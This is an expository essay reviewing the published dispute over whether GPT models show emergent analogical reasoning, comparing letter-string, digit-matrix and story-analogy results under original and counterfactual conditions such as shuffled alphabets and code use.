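# Mitchell's dispute with Webb, Holyoak and Lu over analogical reasoning in language models

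## Letter-string analogies and the claim that GPT-3 can solve them

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could solve several kinds of analogy problem as well as college students or better, without training on them. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) disputed how general that ability is. When they re-posed some of the problems with shuffled or invented alphabets, people did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Webb's team replied that the altered problems test counting. Much of the dispute concerns toy puzzles about rows of letters, which need little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, so a model that solves them is probably either working out a rule or relying on similar puzzles in its training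 data.

Reasoning by analogy means dealing with an unfamiliar problem by comparing it with a more familiar one. Psychologists test it to measure fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about new problems, and these tests work only if the problems are new to the person taking them. The corresponding condition for language models is called "zero-shot", meaning that the model solves a kind of problem without training on it and without worked examples beyond the problem itself. This is hard to establish for GPT-3 because it learned by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in more than 400 billion tokens of web text, and most researchers cannot search that text for similar problems.

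### The puzzle

In a typical letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The worked pair is the source, and i j k l is the target. Most people answer i j k m. They read the change in the source as "replace the last letter with its successor" and do the same to the target.

The answer i j k e also fits, because the more literal rule "replace the last letter with e" describes the source equally well. Lewis and Mitchell therefore say that these problems have no single correct answer, only one that people generally agree on. They note that Webb's team relied on intuition to decide which answer shows abstract reasoning and so counts as correct. Hodel and West (2023) recount in *Response* that Mitchell had earlier objected to the word "accuracy" for the same reason. Both pairs of critics nevertheless adopted the original scoring, so "accuracy"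 in this debate means agreement with the answer that Webb's team judged most abstract, and a solver can lose points for a valid but literal reading.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised the letter-string domain in the early 1980s as a small world for studying how people make analogies in general. Mitchell's 2020 essay *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* describes each string as a miniature situation with its own objects, relationships and groupings. Solving a problem involves seeing which parts of two situations play the same role and ignoring what doesn't matter. Mitchell was Hofstadter's doctoral student, and the two spent six years on a program called Copycat, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021). Copycat solved letter-string problems by a process meant to resemble human thinking. When Mitchell surveyed people on the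 same problems, their preferred answers largely matched the program's.

In one classic problem, the solver is told that a b c changes to a b d and must say what x y z changes to. The letter z has no successor, so most people wrap around to the start of the alphabet and answer x y a. Copycat had no concept of a circular alphabet, and its answers included x y y and w y z. The second is rather elegant, since z can't move forward and x moves back instead, mirroring the change in the source.

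### Webb's problem set

Webb and colleagues wrote a new set of letter-string problems for their study. Each one uses one of six transformations, meaning the change shown in the source:

- Extend the sequence: a b c d → a b c d e
- Successor: a b c d → a b c e
- Predecessor: b c d e → a c d e
- Remove a redundant letter: a b b c d e → a b c d e
- Fix the alphabetic sequence: a b c w e → a b c d e
- Sort: a d c b e → a b c d e

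In the easiest problems the target is another plain run of letters, such as i j k l. Harder problems add up to three "generalizations", differences between source and target that the solver has to see past. There are six of these as well. With the source a b c d → a b c e, the targets look like this:

- Letter to number: 1 2 3 4
- Grouping: i i j j k k l l
- Longer target: i j k l m n o p
- Reversed order: l k j i
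- Interleaved distractor: i x j x k x l x
- Larger interval: i k m o

Any transformation can go with any combination of up to three generalizations, which makes 252 subtypes of problem.

One of the hard examples in the study has the source a b c d → a b c e and a target of 16 letters, which begins x l x l x k x k and carries on in the same way down to i. The x's carry no information, and removing them leaves l l k k j j i i. Treating each pair as one unit gives l k j i, which runs backwards through the alphabet. The solver then has to decide which letter corresponds to the d in the source. That d is both the last letter in its row and the latest in the alphabet, but in l k j i the last letter in the row is i and the latest in the alphabet is l. Changing l to m gives m k j i. Changing i to h, which continues the row's backward direction, gives l k j h. Either way, the solver then has to restore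 the pairs and the x's.

Few people prefer the answer i j k e, but here both answers seem defensible, and a scheme with one right answer per problem has to reject one of them. The example also shows why the puzzle interests psychologists. The solver has to replace a useless first description of the target with a better one before finding any analogy, a process that Webb and colleagues call re-representation.

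### What the 2023 study found

The main results come from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to respond to people's requests, and this training seems to matter. Mitchell had tried the original GPT-3 on letter strings in 2020 and concluded that it could not solve them at all without examples, although after a single worked example it answered the simplest kind correctly five times out of five. Mitchell thought that needing examples defeated the purpose, since people don't learn to make analogies by studying solved ones. Webb's team compared four versions of GPT-3 and found that text-davinci-003 did best overall. In their preprint, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they suggest that the extra training made it easier for the model to take on a task without examples.

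Fifty-seven undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) solved 28 problems each: six at each level from zero to three generalizations, and four that mixed letters with words. GPT-3 received 300 problems at each level. The researchers put every problem in square brackets under the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" and counted whatever the model wrote before the closing bracket as its answer. Both the students and GPT-3 had to produce the string themselves, so guesses would rarely have been correct. The conditions differed slightly because the students first saw instructions and a simple practice problem of another type (a a a changes to b b b; what does c c c change to?).

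GPT-3 did better than the students, with an odds ratio of 1.76 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 2.31. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so someone who gets 75 out of 100 right has odds of 3. GPT-3's odds were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had solved half of the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%; if the students had solved 80%, GPT-3 would have solved about 88%. The ratio does not mean that GPT-3 was 1.76 times as likely to be right, a common misreading according to *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a guide for health researchers. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval lies above 1.

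GPT-3's lead over the UCLA students came mainly from the zero-generalization problems, which are simple puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. These are the most likely to have close matches on the web, so this part of the result is the most open to doubts about training data. The lead also depends on which people the model is compared with. Lewis and Mitchell later gave problems of this kind to paid online participants, who scored higher than the UCLA students had and higher on average than the GPT models.

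GPT-3 and the students both did worse as the problems got harder. Each added generalization roughly halved GPT-3's odds of a right answer (odds ratio 0.51) and cut the students' odds by about a third (0.66). Webb and colleagues also compared their accuracy on each problem subtype and found a correlation of r = 0.7, so the problems that students tended to miss were mostly the ones that GPT-3 missed. The correlation covers only the 41 of 252 subtypes with at least five answers from each.

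I would be a mistake to read too much about mechanism into that correlation.

Hodel and West offer another explanation for why GPT-3 struggles with the same problems as people. People find complex problems hard, so the training text may contain few solutions to them, and a model that relies on that text would struggle with them too.

### The other tests

Letter strings were one of four kinds of problem in the study. Another was digit matrices, which Webb's team made by replacing the shapes in Raven's Progressive Matrices with digits. Raven's is a well-known intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of shapes. In one easy item, the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank, and the answer is 9. Harder items use several rules at once or combine sets of digits by a logical rule. Forty UCLA undergraduates took the test. GPT-3 did better than their average both when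 it generated the answer (odds ratio 1.88, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.91) and when it chose from a list (odds ratio 6.27), though the best student got everything right. Ober's press release for UCLA, *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, gives scores of 80% for GPT-3 and just under 60% for the students. Those percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.7, and Ober does not say which form of the test they come from.

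In Raven's test, a person has to pick out the objects and their attributes before looking for a rule. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their version, which uses digits in brackets, does this step for the model. They argue that the core reasoning is probably the same, because people's error rates on the two tests are very similar. Mitchell disagrees that the two tests are equivalent in complexity and difficulty.

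The remaining tests used ordinary language. On four-term verbal analogies ("love is to hate as rich is to what?"), GPT-3 matched or beat the human scores on three sets of problems and fell slightly short on a fourth. In the story analogies, the task was to pick the story with the same causal structure as another. The students did clearly better than GPT-3 on these (odds ratio 0.37 for GPT-3 relative to the students).

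### The authors' case

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that arose from training on text prediction rather than from training for that ability. Their best evidence against memorization is the digit matrices. They invented the format for the study, so GPT-3 could not have seen these problems and is very unlikely to have seen anything like them. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), their reply to Hodel and West, repeats this argument and adds that the matrices put the digits 1 to 9 into unusual orders and so already depart from the sequences common in text.

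The letter strings are weaker evidence on this point. These problems were new, but Webb, Holyoak and Lu concede in the preprint's supplement that letter-string puzzles appear on some web pages and that GPT-3 may have been trained on some of them. They asked GPT-3 to describe such puzzles or give examples, and its answers showed no familiarity with them. Hodel and West rightly consider this a weak test, because a model can pick up patterns from a type of puzzle and still fail to describe it on request.

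A better argument from the letter strings is that GPT-3 could also apply the rule to words. If a b c changes to a b d, then "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on problems like this, which is hard to explain by copying from other letter puzzles. Webb and colleagues infer that it has an abstract notion of a successor that applies to temperatures as well as letters. But the evidence is narrow, because all of these problems came from five familiar sequences (another was jack, queen, king, ace) and GPT-3's results varied with the transformation.

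The authors also put weight on the similarity between what GPT-3 and people found difficult. In the digit matrices both did worse on problems with a rising or falling sequence, on problems with more distinct rules, and on logic problems where the matching digits did not line up. Psychologists had already found effects of this kind in human analogy-making. The direction was the same for GPT-3, but the size often wasn't. Putting the digits out of line cut the students' odds of a right answer to about half (odds ratio 0.52) and GPT-3's to about a sixteenth (0.06). The correlation across subtypes was 0.39, well below the 0.7 for letter strings. This looks to me

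 like a partly shared ranking of difficulty, which is some way short of a shared method. Webb and colleagues themselves left the method open. They thought GPT-3 might have developed mechanisms like the human ones, or might be solving the problems in some quite different, massively parallel way.

They also reported that the letter-string results depended on the format of the prompt. GPT-3 did worse than in the standard format when they dropped the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" and when they wrote the problem as a single if-then sentence for the model to finish. In both cases its accuracy stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average, and its pattern of errors still correlated with theirs, at 0.6 without the line and 0.76 with the if-then sentence. Mitchell had found a similar sensitivity to format in 2020, when the original GPT-3 failed her first letter-string problems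 "abysmally" but began to get them right once she put spaces between the letters.

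## The case that the ability is narrow

When the added spaces turned GPT-3's wrong answers into right ones, Mitchell joked on Twitter that Copycat was toast, and several prominent users cited her tests as evidence of human-like thinking. Mitchell thought a few scattered trials did not justify that conclusion, so she ran a more systematic set, giving GPT-3 each prompt five times. The results were mixed. After one solved example, GPT-3 could turn i j k into i j l, but it could not make the same change to a five-letter string, which people find easy. A second example, of a different length, did not help. After a third, it got a seven-letter string right on all five trials.

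Some of GPT-3's successes were harder to dismiss. It could treat s s t s t u as three growing groups (s, s t and s t u) and lengthen the last one, and it usually managed this with a longer string too. But when it had to delete a stray x at the start of a string, it always left the x in. Mitchell also saw a problem with the solved examples, because GPT-3 might have copied the look of the finished strings and ignored the source. She had not tested for that.

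Webb's study avoided this problem because text-davinci-003 needed no solved examples. Mitchell responded to the preprint in January 2023 with an essay called "On analogy-making in large language models". According to Hodel and West, she gave letter-string problems on which GPT-3 made mistakes unlike a person's, and she objected to the word "accuracy" and to treating the digit matrices as equivalent to Raven's test. Individual counterexamples are weak evidence here, because Webb and colleagues never claimed that GPT-3 solved every problem, and the UCLA students made plenty of mistakes too. A better test needs a class of problems that are no harder than the originals for a general reasoner but much harder for a model that relies on familiar text.

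### Counterfactual tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) proposed making such problems by taking a task that language models do well and changing one of its usual assumptions, while keeping the reasoning procedure the same. They call the result a counterfactual task. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums. A model that has memorized base-10 sums, or learned tricks that work only in base 10, should do worse in base 9.

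Without writing out its steps, GPT-4 solved 100% of two-digit additions in base 10 but only 23% in base 9. It scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, so its accuracy didn't depend only on how far the base was from 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did better in bases 8 and 16 because they are more common in the training text. They found similar gaps across 11 tasks, including chess openings, guitar chords and logic puzzles, though the models usually stayed above chance.

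The comparison is only fair if the altered task is about as hard as the original, and Wu and colleagues admit this is hard to guarantee. One of their tasks is to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, so a lower score could come from the extra step. A model might also fail because it did not process the new assumption. To check for this, the researchers add comprehension questions, such as which number comes next in base 9.

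They also think a model can both reason and recite. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, 16 worked examples also raised its base-9 score from 39% to 88%.

In letter-string problems, the obvious assumption to change is the order of the alphabet. Suppose b and u trade places, so that the alphabet begins a u c d e. In the source a u c d → a u c e, the last letter is then replaced by its successor, just as in a b c d → a b c e. If GPT-3 has an abstract notion of a successor, as Webb's team believes, it should be able to apply that notion to any order given in the prompt. The rival explanation is "approximate retrieval", which Webb et al. (2025) describe as mimicry of similar material in the training data. The ordinary alphabet appears all over the web, so a model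 could learn which letters tend to follow i j k without learning anything general about succession.

Wu and colleagues did not test people, so it is hard to tell whether altering a problem made it harder for people as well as for models. Both groups that applied the method to Webb's letter strings did test people.

### Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West shuffled the whole alphabet and printed the new order above each problem. It began x y l k w b, and a little later included the run t n j r q a.

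They also changed the step size from one letter to two. In the ordinary alphabet, the successor problem became a b c d → a b c f. In the shuffled one, it became x y l k → x y l b, with the target t n j r. The answer is t n j a, because a comes two places after r. Source and target both use the larger step, so these still count as zero-generalization problems.

Before testing people, Hodel and West showed GPT-3's failures to Taylor Webb, the original study's first author. Webb expected people to find the altered problems much harder too. But 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington, who each solved 18 problems, did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals.

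GPT-3 received 50 problems of each type. With both changes in place, its accuracy was below 0.1 on four of the six types: extending the sequence, successor, predecessor and fixing the sequence. It held up on removing a redundant letter, which only requires spotting a doubled letter and so doesn't depend on the alphabet's order. Hodel and West are less clear about sorting. Their discussion counts it among the types that held up, but they also report a significant decline on every type except removing a letter. GPT-3 did worst where it had to supply a letter from the new order. That fits Hodel and West's view that GPT-3 depends on the familiar alphabet, but also the later reply from Webb's team that the problems test counting.

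The scores near zero come from tests that combine two changes. With the shuffled alphabet and ordinary steps, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every problem type except predecessor. Hodel and West take this as a sign that it could process the new alphabet. Keeping 30% is a low bar for that conclusion, and the result also means that shuffling explains only part of the collapse. They tested one shuffled alphabet on one model, so the experiment can't show whether a milder change would have lowered accuracy less.

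Hodel and West are also wary of what a human comparison can prove. They point out that adults would probably beat children on these problems, and nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new problems. They use the students' results only to confirm that the altered problems are reasonable. On this view, the evidence against a general ability is that GPT-3's accuracy fell when the alphabet changed and the students' did not. It matters little whether GPT-3 or the students scored higher on the original problems.

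### Lewis and Mitchell's graded alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell made the same kind of change to varying degrees. They used four levels of shuffling, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and made seven alphabets at each level. They also invented two alphabets of ten non-letter symbols each. For each level, and for the ordinary alphabet, they wrote 420 problems spread evenly over Webb's six transformations. They wrote another 40 for the symbol alphabets, all successor or predecessor problems. Every problem in this first study had zero generalizations.

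Lewis and Mitchell recruited 136 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each person solved 14 problems. The models were GPT-3 (the version Webb's team had used), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompts, including one close to the instructions given to people, and reported results from the prompt that worked best for the models, one that came from Hodel and West.

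Across all alphabets, people's accuracy was 0.75, against 0.49 for GPT-3, 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.45 for GPT-4. These averages mix ordinary and altered alphabets, so the evidence that the alteration caused the gap comes from the accuracy for each kind of alphabet. People's accuracy stayed roughly level however many letters had moved, and was about the same with symbols. The models did worse once letters had moved, and their accuracy dropped sharply again with symbols. The averages probably overstate the models' accuracy a little relative to people's, because symbol problems made up about 14% of the human answers and only 2% of each model's.

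People clearly outperformed the models on most of the six transformations, but not on extending the sequence, and GPT-3 also did about as well as people on removing a redundant letter. Extending the sequence was one of the types on which GPT-3 had scored below 0.1 in Hodel and West's tests. Lewis and Mitchell used steps of one letter, so Hodel and West's larger step probably caused much of that earlier failure.

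These participants also outscored the UCLA students on the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suggest in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an enlarged version of the study, that differences in procedure or participants may explain this. The difference matters little to the argument about generality, which rests on how much each group's accuracy changed.

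GPT-4 scored slightly below the older GPT-3 overall, and GPT-3.5 scored well below both. Lewis and Mitchell suspect that training the newer models to chat made them worse at completing patterns. If so, some of the difference in scores has little to do with reasoning.

### What kinds of mistakes they made

Some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable but follow a different rule. Lewis and Mitchell hand-sorted 184 human errors and about 160 from each of two models. In every example in the table, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way.

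| Kind of error | Example | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits an alternative rule | i j k e | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| Applies a rule that doesn't fit the source | i j k l m | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| Related to the target, but with no clear rule | i j k q | 34% | 43% | 55% |
| Unrelated to the target | z y x b | 13% | 3% | 8% |

People were more likely than either model to give an answer that made sense under another rule. Most of these rules were literal, such as "replace the last letter with e", and GPT-4 found literal rules too. People also found more inventive rules. In problems about fixing a sequence, some people worked out how many places the wrong letter had moved and then moved a letter in the target by the same amount. Neither model did this.

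The models made their own kinds of mistakes, such as adding two letters instead of one, reversing the target, or using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. Approximate retrieval would predict the last of these, but Lewis and Mitchell don't report how often it happened.

A rough calculation suggests that strict scoring didn't create the gap. If every answer that fits an alternative rule counted as correct, people's accuracy would rise from 0.75 to about 0.85 and GPT-4's from 0.45 to about 0.57. GPT-4 would gain slightly more because it made more errors to begin with, but it would remain far behind. GPT-3 would gain only about three percentage points. These figures are approximate because the researchers sampled the same number of the models' errors from each problem type and alphabet, regardless of how common errors were in each.

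### Harder letter strings

The enlarged study added seven longer symbol alphabets and problems with one to three generalizations, and raised the number of participants on letter strings to 263. The zero-generalization results appear to be the original data, because both include 1,876 human answers, so they don't count as an independent replication. The table gives accuracy over all the alphabets tested at each level.

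| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Adding one generalization to the problems cut people's accuracy by more than half and narrowed their lead over the models. GPT-3 nearly matched people at that level, but the comparison is uneven because people did very badly on the one-generalization symbol problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on those.

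These results limit the claim that people are robust. People coped with an unfamiliar alphabet when the problem was otherwise simple, but their accuracy dropped substantially when a problem combined a symbol alphabet with even one generalization. With three generalizations, people and models did poorly in every alphabet, even the ordinary one. Scores that low leave little room for a further drop, so the hardest problems provide almost no evidence about whether the alphabet matters. The letter-string evidence that the models' ability is narrow therefore comes mainly from the easy problems.

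### Digit matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices, which Webb's team regards as its best evidence against memorization. They replaced the digits with symbols in one version and, in another, moved the blank from the bottom right corner, where it had always been. A simple problem might then have a row of sixes, a row of nines, and a last row of 8, blank, 8. They gave 301 people ten matrices each and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

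| | Original digits | Symbols | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

Both models beat people on the original matrices, and replacing the digits with symbols barely affected their performance. This is good evidence for Webb's side, because a model that relied on familiar runs of digits should have struggled with arbitrary symbols. But the symbol test left out problems with a rising or falling sequence, since the symbols have no order. It therefore can't show whether the models would cope with an unfamiliar order, as the shuffled alphabets can.

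Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points, even though the rule governing the matrix stayed the same. People did slightly better than before. GPT-4 could identify the blank's position, so it had at least processed the layout. A possible explanation is that a blank in the last position lets a model continue the text, as its training prepared it to do, whereas a blank in the middle requires it to fill a gap. Whatever the cause, this drop is hard to attribute to difficulty counting through an unfamiliar alphabet.

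The evidence from the story analogies is weaker because there were only 18 problems, each with two stories to choose from. Lewis and Mitchell noticed in the original data that GPT-4 did better when the correct story came first. In their own test, it got all 18 right in that order and 13 in the other, while people scored 78% either way. If order made no difference, five changed answers would all go in the same direction about one time in 16, so this result alone is only suggestive. The same bias appears in the data from Webb's team (16 correct against 11), which makes the effect more believable, although both tests used the same stories.

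GPT-4 averaged 86% correct across both orders, higher than people did. Lewis and Mitchell then rewrote the correct stories because many of them matched the original sentence by sentence, which a solver could have used as a shortcut. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 72% and people's to 70%. GPT-4's drop was larger, but Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

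Their conclusions became more cautious between the two papers. In the first, they wrote that GPT models still lack the kind of abstract reasoning needed for human-like fluid intelligence. In the second, they allowed that language models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning but said it often isn't robust. They also changed "Large Language Models" to "GPT Models" in the title of the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025). They agreed with Webb's team that simple prompts without examples were the right test of analogical reasoning. They did not try chain-of-thought prompts or models trained specifically for reasoning, and left both to later studies.

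## Whether a shuffled alphabet tests analogy or counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu accept that GPT models do badly with shuffled alphabets, but they dispute the reason. Their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, came out as a preprint in April 2024 and in the journal PNAS Nexus in May 2025. They argue that the altered problems require counting through a list, and that language models are bad at this. If so, GPT-4 could grasp the analogy and still produce the wrong letter. Lewis and Mitchell answer that the problems need no counting.

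### One problem solved two ways

Lewis and Mitchell illustrate the disagreement with a problem in Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet:

- Places 1 to 13: x y l k w b f z t n j r q
- Places 14 to 26: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

The source is b f z t → b f z n, and the target is p d i c. One way to solve it is to replace each letter with its position in the alphabet:

- Source: 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10
- Target: 21 22 23 24 → 21 22 23 25

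The 25th letter is s, so the answer is p d i s. (Lewis and Mitchell's printed numbers start the source at 5, a slip that doesn't change the answer.)

The other way is to look at the alphabet. The letter n comes straight after t, so the rule is "replace the last letter with the next one". The letter after c is s, which again gives p d i s. This solver doesn't need to work out that c is the 24th letter.

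Counting matters more when the step is two letters. In one such problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. The shuffled alphabet contains the sequence v g m, so the last letter moves two places, from position 16 to 18. It also contains f z t, so f in position 7 becomes t in position 9, and the answer is k w b t. A person can still do this by eye, but has to notice the skipped letter and then skip one too.

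In some problems the letters are spaced two apart, as in x l w g t → x l w f t. The solver has to see that x, l, w and t belong to a sequence of every other letter in the shuffled alphabet to understand why f replaces g.

Hodel and West used the larger step to rule out the possibility that GPT-3 was just copying the sequence of letters in its prompt. The larger step makes copying less useful, but it also gives Webb's team better grounds for complaint.

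### GPT-4 with and without code

To test the counting explanation, Webb's team let GPT-4 write and run code. Their problems used Hodel and West's alphabet, Webb's six transformations and steps of one and two letters, with no added generalizations. For comparison, 99 people solved problems with a step of one and another 97 solved problems with a step of two.

GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right. With code, it did about as well as people (P = 0.92). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 92% of the time, but that doesn't prove the two were equal. In the preprint, the code version solved 70 of 120 problems (58%), and a sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

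On the problem containing q a h v, GPT-4 wrote a short program that put the alphabet in a list and looked up each letter's position. It found that the last letter had moved forward two places, applied the same shift to f and got t. The researchers had not told it to use code or mentioned that positions mattered.

The preprint compared GPT-4 alone, which the researchers told to give only the answer, with the code version, which usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before answering. The journal version adds two controls. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps without code, it did better than when it answered directly (P = 0.004), but still clearly worse than people or the code version. When the researchers told the code version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, almost the same as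 GPT-4 alone. Together, these results are convincing evidence that running the code caused most of the improvement.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 could have memorized the answers, because Hodel and West had posted their problems online before the model's training data ended. GPT-4 with code did about as well on a new shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older GPT-4 did about as badly as the newer one. Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results.

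What the code fixed is less clear. The preprint's error counts give these results for the code version, out of ten problems in each cell:

| Transformation | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a redundant letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |

The zeros for fixing a sequence overstate the failure, because 16 of those 20 wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule. The sorting failures are harder to explain by difficulty with counting. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, or 1 4 3 2 5 → 1 2 3 4 5 in position numbers. The target h r q a j is 15 12 13 14 11. Once a solver has those numbers, putting them in order takes no further counting, yet the code version failed 14 of 20 sorting problems. Six of the failures followed a valid alternative rule, such as swapping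 the second and fourth letters. Counting doesn't explain the other eight unless GPT-4 didn't look up the positions in those cases. People had a broadly similar pattern across the six transformations, so this weakness may not be peculiar to the model.

GPT-4 correctly extended a sequence by a step of two only once in ten attempts, and this result is also ambiguous. In the nine failures, it continued by a step of one without using code to measure the step in the source. Webb's team treats this as more evidence of trouble with counting. But GPT-4 may have given the usual answer to a familiar-looking problem without checking it against the source, as would be expected if it relied on approximate retrieval.

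In the journal article, 38% of the code version's errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. I would not put much weight on this match. Lewis and Mitchell's participants had solved a different set of problems, and in the preprint, where the figure was 46%, most of these errors came from fixing a sequence.

### Lewis and Mitchell's rebuttal

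Lewis and Mitchell responded to the preprint in November 2024, in the enlarged version of their study. Its journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, appeared in February 2025, three months before Webb's. Their rebuttal therefore doesn't address the two added controls or anything else new in Webb's journal version.

Their main objection is that a solver only needs to understand general concepts such as "next" and "previous" and what they mean in the alphabet provided. This is true of the b f z t problem, and of the successor, predecessor and extension problems in their first study, all of which used a step of one. Webb's journal version repeats that the problems "require" converting letters to positions. It cites only Lewis and Mitchell's first paper and doesn't answer this objection.

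They also argue that counting violates the spirit of the letter-string domain. Hofstadter and Mitchell had written that solving these problems shouldn't involve arithmetic, such as knowing how many places separate i from t. This is a good reason to design problems that don't need arithmetic, but it doesn't show how a model tries to solve them. The objection also applies more to Hodel and West's larger step than to Webb's team, who could agree that a test of analogy shouldn't depend on counting.

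Lewis and Mitchell point out that code helped less with fixing and sorting, where they think position numbers are less useful. But the numbers should have been very useful in the sorting example, and GPT-4 still did badly, which suggests a stronger version of their point.

They add that Webb's team didn't try the code version on symbol alphabets. Code can look up a symbol in a list as easily as a letter, so the counting explanation predicts a large improvement there too. That experiment would have been useful because the models' accuracy dropped most on symbol alphabets.

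### Finding the next letter and naming the gap

Both teams tested separately whether the models could handle an altered alphabet, and got very different results.

Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by showing the models an alphabet and asking which letter came after, or before, a given one. When both letters were in their usual places, the models were almost always right. For cases where at least one letter had moved, the table gives the range of scores across the four levels of shuffling. It also gives the scores for symbols.

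| Model | Next letter | Previous letter | Next symbol | Previous symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 76–85% | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 89–99% | 49–92% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 99–100% | 93–100% | 100% | 100% |

Webb's team asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in their shuffled alphabet. For intervals from −2 to 2, it was right 10.8% of the time. They see this as further evidence that its difficulty comes from counting.

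GPT-4's near-perfect comprehension scores show that it could find a neighboring letter without code. That undermines the claim that it had to convert letters to positions, at least when the letters were one step apart. But the comprehension check gave GPT-4 the relation in words, so it only had to find the letter. In an analogy problem, the solver first has to recognize from t and n that the relation is "next". The interval test is closer to that part of the task, and GPT-4 did very poorly on it.

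GPT-4 probably also failed on most pairs of neighboring letters, which require hardly any counting. If the test covered the intervals evenly, pairs one step apart made up at least 40% of it. Even if all of GPT-4's correct answers came from those pairs, it got no more than about 27% of them right. It may have answered from the ordinary alphabet, where n comes six places before t, which would support Mitchell's side of the argument. Or it may have had trouble expressing a relation as a number, in which case the test is weak evidence of whether it could recognize "next". It would help to ask GPT-4 directly whether n is the next letter after t, because that question doesn't require a number as an answer.

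The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell left at least six letters in place, while Hodel and West's alphabet, which Webb's team used, is far more scrambled. The two scores therefore aren't directly comparable, though I think the gap between near 100% and 10.8% is too large for these differences alone to explain.

The older models' results support Webb's team somewhat more. When letters had moved, GPT-3 named the next letter correctly about 82% of the time. If an analogy required two such steps, one to read the source and one to change the target, and errors were independent, GPT-3 would succeed only about 67% of the time. Trouble reading the alphabet could therefore explain some of its failures on shuffled letters. It can't easily explain the failures on symbol problems, because GPT-3 got every next-symbol question right and its accuracy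 on the analogies still dropped.

GPT-3.5 was least accurate at naming the previous letter when only two letters had moved (49%), and much more accurate when ten had (92%). An alphabet with ten letters out of place should be no easier to count through. More plausibly, GPT-3.5 was more likely to answer from the normal alphabet when few letters had moved.

### When a test requires another skill

Webb's team describes counting as an "auxiliary task demand", a skill that a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. For example, a child who reads poorly might fail a written arithmetic problem, so in a fair test of arithmetic someone would read the problem aloud. Researchers who test young children and animals have long had to watch for such demands. Webb and colleagues add that abilities found together in people need not occur together in an artificial system, so a model might be good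 at analogies and bad at counting.

The principle is sound, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure unless they show that the test requires the extra skill. The case that it does is much stronger for a step of two than for a step of one. Webb's participants did worse with the larger step, as did GPT-4 without code. Hodel and West's students did well with the larger step, but unlike Webb's participants, they had first seen an example in the shuffled alphabet.

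The two kinds of problem should therefore be judged separately. Counting could explain much of GPT-3's steep drop in accuracy in Hodel and West's hardest condition, which combined a shuffled alphabet with a step of two. It is a poor explanation for the drop Lewis and Mitchell found on simple successor problems, because those only required GPT-4 to use a relation it could follow when asked directly.

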